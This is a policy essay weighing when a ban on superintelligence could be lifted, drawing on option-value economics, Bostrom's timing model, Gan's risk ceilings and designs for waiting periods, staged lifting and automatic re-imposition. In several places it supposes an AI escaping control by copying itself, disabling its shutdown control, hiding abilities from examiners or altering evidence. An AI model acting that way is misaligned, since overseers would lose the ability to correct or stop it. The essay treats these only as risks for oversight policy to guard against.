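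Someone who shares Dean Ball's view that catastrophe is very unlikely anyway would use the middle column, or something lower. Someone who shares Tegmark's view would use a figure well above 10%. Even if they agreed on how likely a safety argument was to be flawed, their estimates of the risk could differ a hundredfold or more, enough for them to disagree on whether to proceed. If a legislature limited the risk of catastrophe to one in a million and used the right-hand column, the argument could have no more than about a one in 100,000 chance of being flawed, and few scientific arguments of any complexity could justify that much confidence.

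Scientists can reduce the risk from a flawed argument by adding independent ones. A second independent argument, also with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, would cut the total risk in the first example to about two in a billion. A thousand experts who have all read the same argument do not provide this protection, because they could share a wrong assumption, as chemists did about CFCs.

Ord and colleagues recommend asking other people to repeat the calculations, estimating the risk from different theories, and having one team look for danger while another tries to judge it objectively. They praise a 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider for combining three arguments. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Any that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. Stable, uncharged black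 holes would either grow too slowly to matter or, when made by cosmic rays, would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Researchers could build the first two layers of a similar case for superintelligence, perhaps from a proof about its shutdown controls and from experiments on weaker systems. They would have no equivalent of the third layer, the physicists' evidence from collisions that had occurred in nature for billions of years, because nobody has ever observed a superintelligence.

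## A consensus that can change and a decision that cannot be undone

When experts wrongly called a technology safe in the past, people usually had time to change course. Governments phased out CFCs and leaded petrol, and Britain slaughtered millions of cattle over BSE. Some of the harm was permanent, but people could still stop making the product. If experts certified a superintelligence as controllable and found their mistake a year later, they could withdraw the finding, but it might be too late to recall the system, which could already have copied itself to computers that nobody could find.

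A legislature could restore a ban after lifting it, but it may be impossible to reverse the damage once someone builds a superintelligence that escapes control. New evidence is still useful after the ban is lifted and before such a system is built, but that period could be short if companies had stockpiled chips and planned their training runs during the ban.

### What more research is worth

Economists worked out in the 1970s how to value the chance to change one's mind. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, studied decisions about developing land whose future value in its natural state is uncertain. An owner who waits can still build if the land turns out to matter little, but one who builds can't restore the land after learning that it mattered a great deal. According to *Information and the Dynamics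 of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986), a planner who ignores the chance of learning more will always understate the case for leaving the land alone.

Economists call the value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value, or option value. The OECD explains that it arises when a decision involves uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn more. Superintelligence clearly involves uncertainty and an irreversible step, but only research can provide the opportunity to learn more.

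Suppose scientists broadly agree that a project is safe, but there is a 3% chance they are wrong. If success counts as a gain of 1, catastrophe as a loss of 20 and keeping the ban as 0, the expected value of lifting the ban now is 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.37, so lifting it now is better than keeping it forever.

Suppose that the government first waits for further research, which would expose half of the unsafe cases and raise no false alarms. If the research exposes a flaw, the ban stays and the result is 0. The chance of catastrophe falls to 1.5%, so waiting is worth 0.97 × 1 − 0.015 × 20 = 0.67. The extra 0.30 is the option value. If the government had already let someone build the system, the same discovery would be worth nothing because the government could no longer act on it.

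Waiting is therefore better unless the delay destroys more than about 45% of the value (1 − 0.37/0.67). This figure assumes that delay shrinks the possible loss by the same proportion as the gain. If the loss stays at 20, for example because it includes everyone who might live in future centuries, the limit is about 31%.

| Share of unsafe cases that research exposes | Value of waiting, before the cost of delay | Most that delay can destroy if gain and loss both shrink | Most that delay can destroy if only the gain shrinks |
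|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.97 | 62% | 62% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 45% | 31% |
| 10% | 0.43 | 14% | 6% |
| 2% | 0.38 | 3% | 1% |
| 0% | 0.37 | 0% | 0% |

Waiting is no longer the better choice when research would reveal little. If research exposed only 2% of unsafe cases and the delay lost 4% of the value, it would be better to lift the ban at once. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that a company should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

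Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives regardless of what the planner chooses, either with time or from a separate research programme. If a ban stopped that research, as Dean Ball fears, the option value of keeping the ban would be close to zero. Supporters of a ban therefore have a strong reason to protect and fund safety research, because their best argument for waiting depends on it.

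But poor research would also make the experts' agreement less reliable. If researchers could find only 2% of the flaws in a control method, their failure to find one would be weak evidence that the method was sound, and the true chance of error might be well above 3%. In this example, lifting the ban would be expected to do more harm than good once the chance of error exceeds one in 21, or about 4.8%. Above that level, the ban should stay even if nobody expects to learn anything more.

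### People who die during a ban

Inaction can also cause irreversible harm. Fisher and Hanemann's example is a polluted lake that may never recover if the authorities wait too long to clean it up. People who want superintelligence built soon say that lives lost during a delay cannot be recovered either.

Bostrom (2026) makes the most developed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could cure ageing and most disease. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching a superintelligence immediately increases their life expectancy as long as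 the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years.

Bostrom's model differs from the earlier example mostly in what is at stake, and only partly in the science. In the earlier example, catastrophe was 20 times as bad as success was good. Bostrom's average person loses 40 years of life in a catastrophe and gains 1,360 from success, so success is 34 times as good as catastrophe is bad. With those stakes, the same 3% chance of error and the same research, waiting would be worthwhile only if the research took less than about a week. In the earlier example, if delay destroyed 2.5% of the value each year (the yearly death rate in Bostrom's model), waiting could be worthwhile for 15 to 24 years.

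Bostrom's threshold depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%.

He also asks how long to wait when research gradually reduces the risk. In his simplest model, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is not to wait. The table shows the result for a starting risk of 20%.

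| Cut in the remaining risk each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

Bostrom finds that long delays make sense only when the starting risk is very high and progress on safety is neither very fast nor very slow. Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, as in the option-value example, and a long delay is unnecessary if the safety work is finished early.

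In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive, and most of his critics attack this choice. In an online discussion of the paper, several people objected that existing people care whether humanity survives them, so leaving out that concern misrepresents what they want. Bostrom answered that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view of ethics, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments spend much less on the distant future than on their current citizens.

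His result changes a great deal if people give even a little weight to future generations. One commenter modified the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone born later. If the starting risk is 20% and research halves it every year, the best delay rises from 2.6 years to about 8.3, and the risk at launch falls from 3.4% to about 0.06%. A government whose voters cared at least this much about future generations would have a good reason to wait, provided that research kept making progress.

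Other commenters pointed out that death is not the worst possible outcome, since a few powerful people might use an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. Some objected that ordinary medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would justify waiting longer, and in his model the delays lengthen if the death rate falls. But he didn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which matters a lot to an argument about the harm of delay.

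In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, who has long written about AI risk, objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a complete ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes the gamble of building superintelligence. This supports the Statement's separate condition of strong public buy-in. Consent would not make the experts right about safety, but some of the people who would die because of a delay might still prefer to wait.

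### Dangers that grow during a ban

Waiting also exposes humanity to other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which a safe superintelligence might help prevent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) favours waiting as long as a year of safety research reduces the launch risk by more than a year of waiting adds in other risks. If research cuts a 3% launch risk by a tenth each year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, it is worth waiting about 11 years. If that chance is 0.5%, it is better not to wait. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational.

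A ban that doesn't stop all the work could be worse than no ban. Bostrom notes that the work could move to less scrupulous countries, go underground, or shift to military laboratories under a national security exemption. If a secret project carried a 30% risk of catastrophe, its launch would be worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 20 = −5.3 in the units of the first example. If the chance of such a launch while the government waited were more than about 5%, lifting the ban for the careful project would be better. But this assumes that the careful project would forestall the secret one. If lifting the ban only allowed careless developers to work openly, keeping an imperfect ban could still be better.

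Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that much depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates the danger of operating a model, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. A pause stops the danger of advancing while it lasts, but the danger of operating existing models continues, so even a perfectly enforced ban on superintelligence would leave people exposed to the systems they already had.

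Gan's main scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator promises to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe to about 1%, and to delay the leading developer by no more than 12 months so that a rival country cannot catch up. Safety research has to make the strongest model about 57 times less dangerous, which would take at least 17 months even if the developer used all its computing power on it. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so with the 12-month delay the regulator has 30 months in total. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

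Under the most cautious policy that Gan studies in detail, the developer spends the early months entirely on safety research. It then follows its original schedule a few months late, which takes a smaller share of its computing power because the total keeps growing. At the lowest productivity at which this works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. That is still too high to justify lifting the ban in the first example. The deadline prevents more research, and the regulator would not need a deadline if the rival obeyed the same ban.

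### Rules that allow for new evidence

A law can allow for changes in scientific opinion in several ways, but each works much better before a superintelligence exists than afterwards.

| Design | How it uses new evidence | After a superintelligence exists |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | The ban stays until agreement has held for a set time | It has already ended |
| Staged lifting | Each increase in capability needs a new check | It can stop stronger systems, but not the existing one |
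| Automatic return of the ban | The ban comes back if stated evidence appears | It binds people, but not a system that has escaped |
| Standing review | Experts keep re-examining the evidence | It works only while people can still act on its findings |

#### Waiting period

A waiting period gives researchers time to find a mistake in the consensus. If they had a 20% chance of finding it each year, it would go undetected through a five-year wait 33% of the time and a ten-year wait 11% of the time. But waiting does not help if nobody is studying the relevant question, as happened with CFCs.

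The law should therefore require a minimum number of serious attempts to break the method, as well as a minimum number of years. Bostrom's model similarly adds a new test each time research has reduced the risk by another fifth. Those tests are weak, since a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass 90% of them, so a few passes would be poor evidence of safety. Developers should also have to start again if they change the method.

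Bostrom would put the wait much later. He recommends moving quickly until a system is ready and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system. This is probably good advice for systems well short of superintelligence. Applied to a superintelligence, it assumes that people could confine the system while studying it, which is part of what the experts were supposed to establish. Gan adds that a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the risk limit.

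#### Staged lifting

Under staged lifting, as in Finke's proposal to raise the limits gradually, a developer builds a slightly stronger system and then stops for a check. The check would be most informative if experts had to predict in writing how the system would behave. If they were wrong, the next stage would wait until they understood why. If each of five checks had a 30% chance of revealing a flaw, all five would miss it only about 17% of the time.

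Stages do not make development safer by themselves. In Gan's model, the danger of advancing depends on how far capability moves, not how fast, so ten small steps are as dangerous as one big step of the same total size unless people learn something between them. Stages would also prevent a sudden leap at the end of a long ban, when developers might have far more chips and better algorithms than when it began.

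The main weakness is that nobody may know in advance which step will produce a superintelligence. Limits on computing power are an unreliable guide because better data and algorithms let developers train a stronger system with the same computing power. Inspectors would also need to measure systems' abilities and stop development well short of the level they feared.

#### Automatic return of the ban

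Legislators are often slow to admit a mistake, so a law could restore the ban by default. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had such a provision. Any participant could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no country could block the return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise this, so an automatic rule can restore restrictions in law without ensuring that countries obey them.

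A law on superintelligence would need a much shorter deadline and triggers that are hard to dispute, such as a model disabling its own shutdown control in a test, an error in a proof that the certificate relied on, or the discovery that a system had hidden an ability from its examiners. A monthly test that gave a false alarm 1% of the time would have a 45% chance of giving at least one in five years. Requiring a second laboratory to confirm the result would cut this to under 1%, if the two laboratories' errors were independent. Developers should have to stop work while the second laboratory checks, since a few idle weeks would do far less harm than a missed warning.

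The rule would be most useful after the ban is lifted and before the first superintelligence is built. After that, the government could still use it to stop companies from training new systems and to order them to shut down the existing one, but the shutdown order would work only if people still controlled the system.

#### Standing review

A standing review would keep a group of experts at work during the ban and after it. They could warn that a certificate had become unreliable or report that the condition for lifting the ban had been met. Reporting that the condition had been met matters because a ban can outlast its purpose. Bostrom describes how leaders might keep postponing the launch, as a swimmer puts off entering cold water. Whoever is in charge might also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another decade. To guard against this, the reviewers should have to publish, at fixed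 dates, what evidence would change their answer.

Reviewers could also estimate how much they would learn by waiting longer. One team could plant flaws in the safeguards of weaker systems and count how many another team found. If the second team found 50 out of 100, that would be some evidence for the 50% in the option-value example. Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the figure for accidental flaws would probably be lower.

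Once a superintelligence existed, reviewers could detect a gradual change in its behaviour only from evidence it had not written or altered, and their warning would help only if someone could still shut it down. Review should therefore be strictest before the first training run that might produce a superintelligence.
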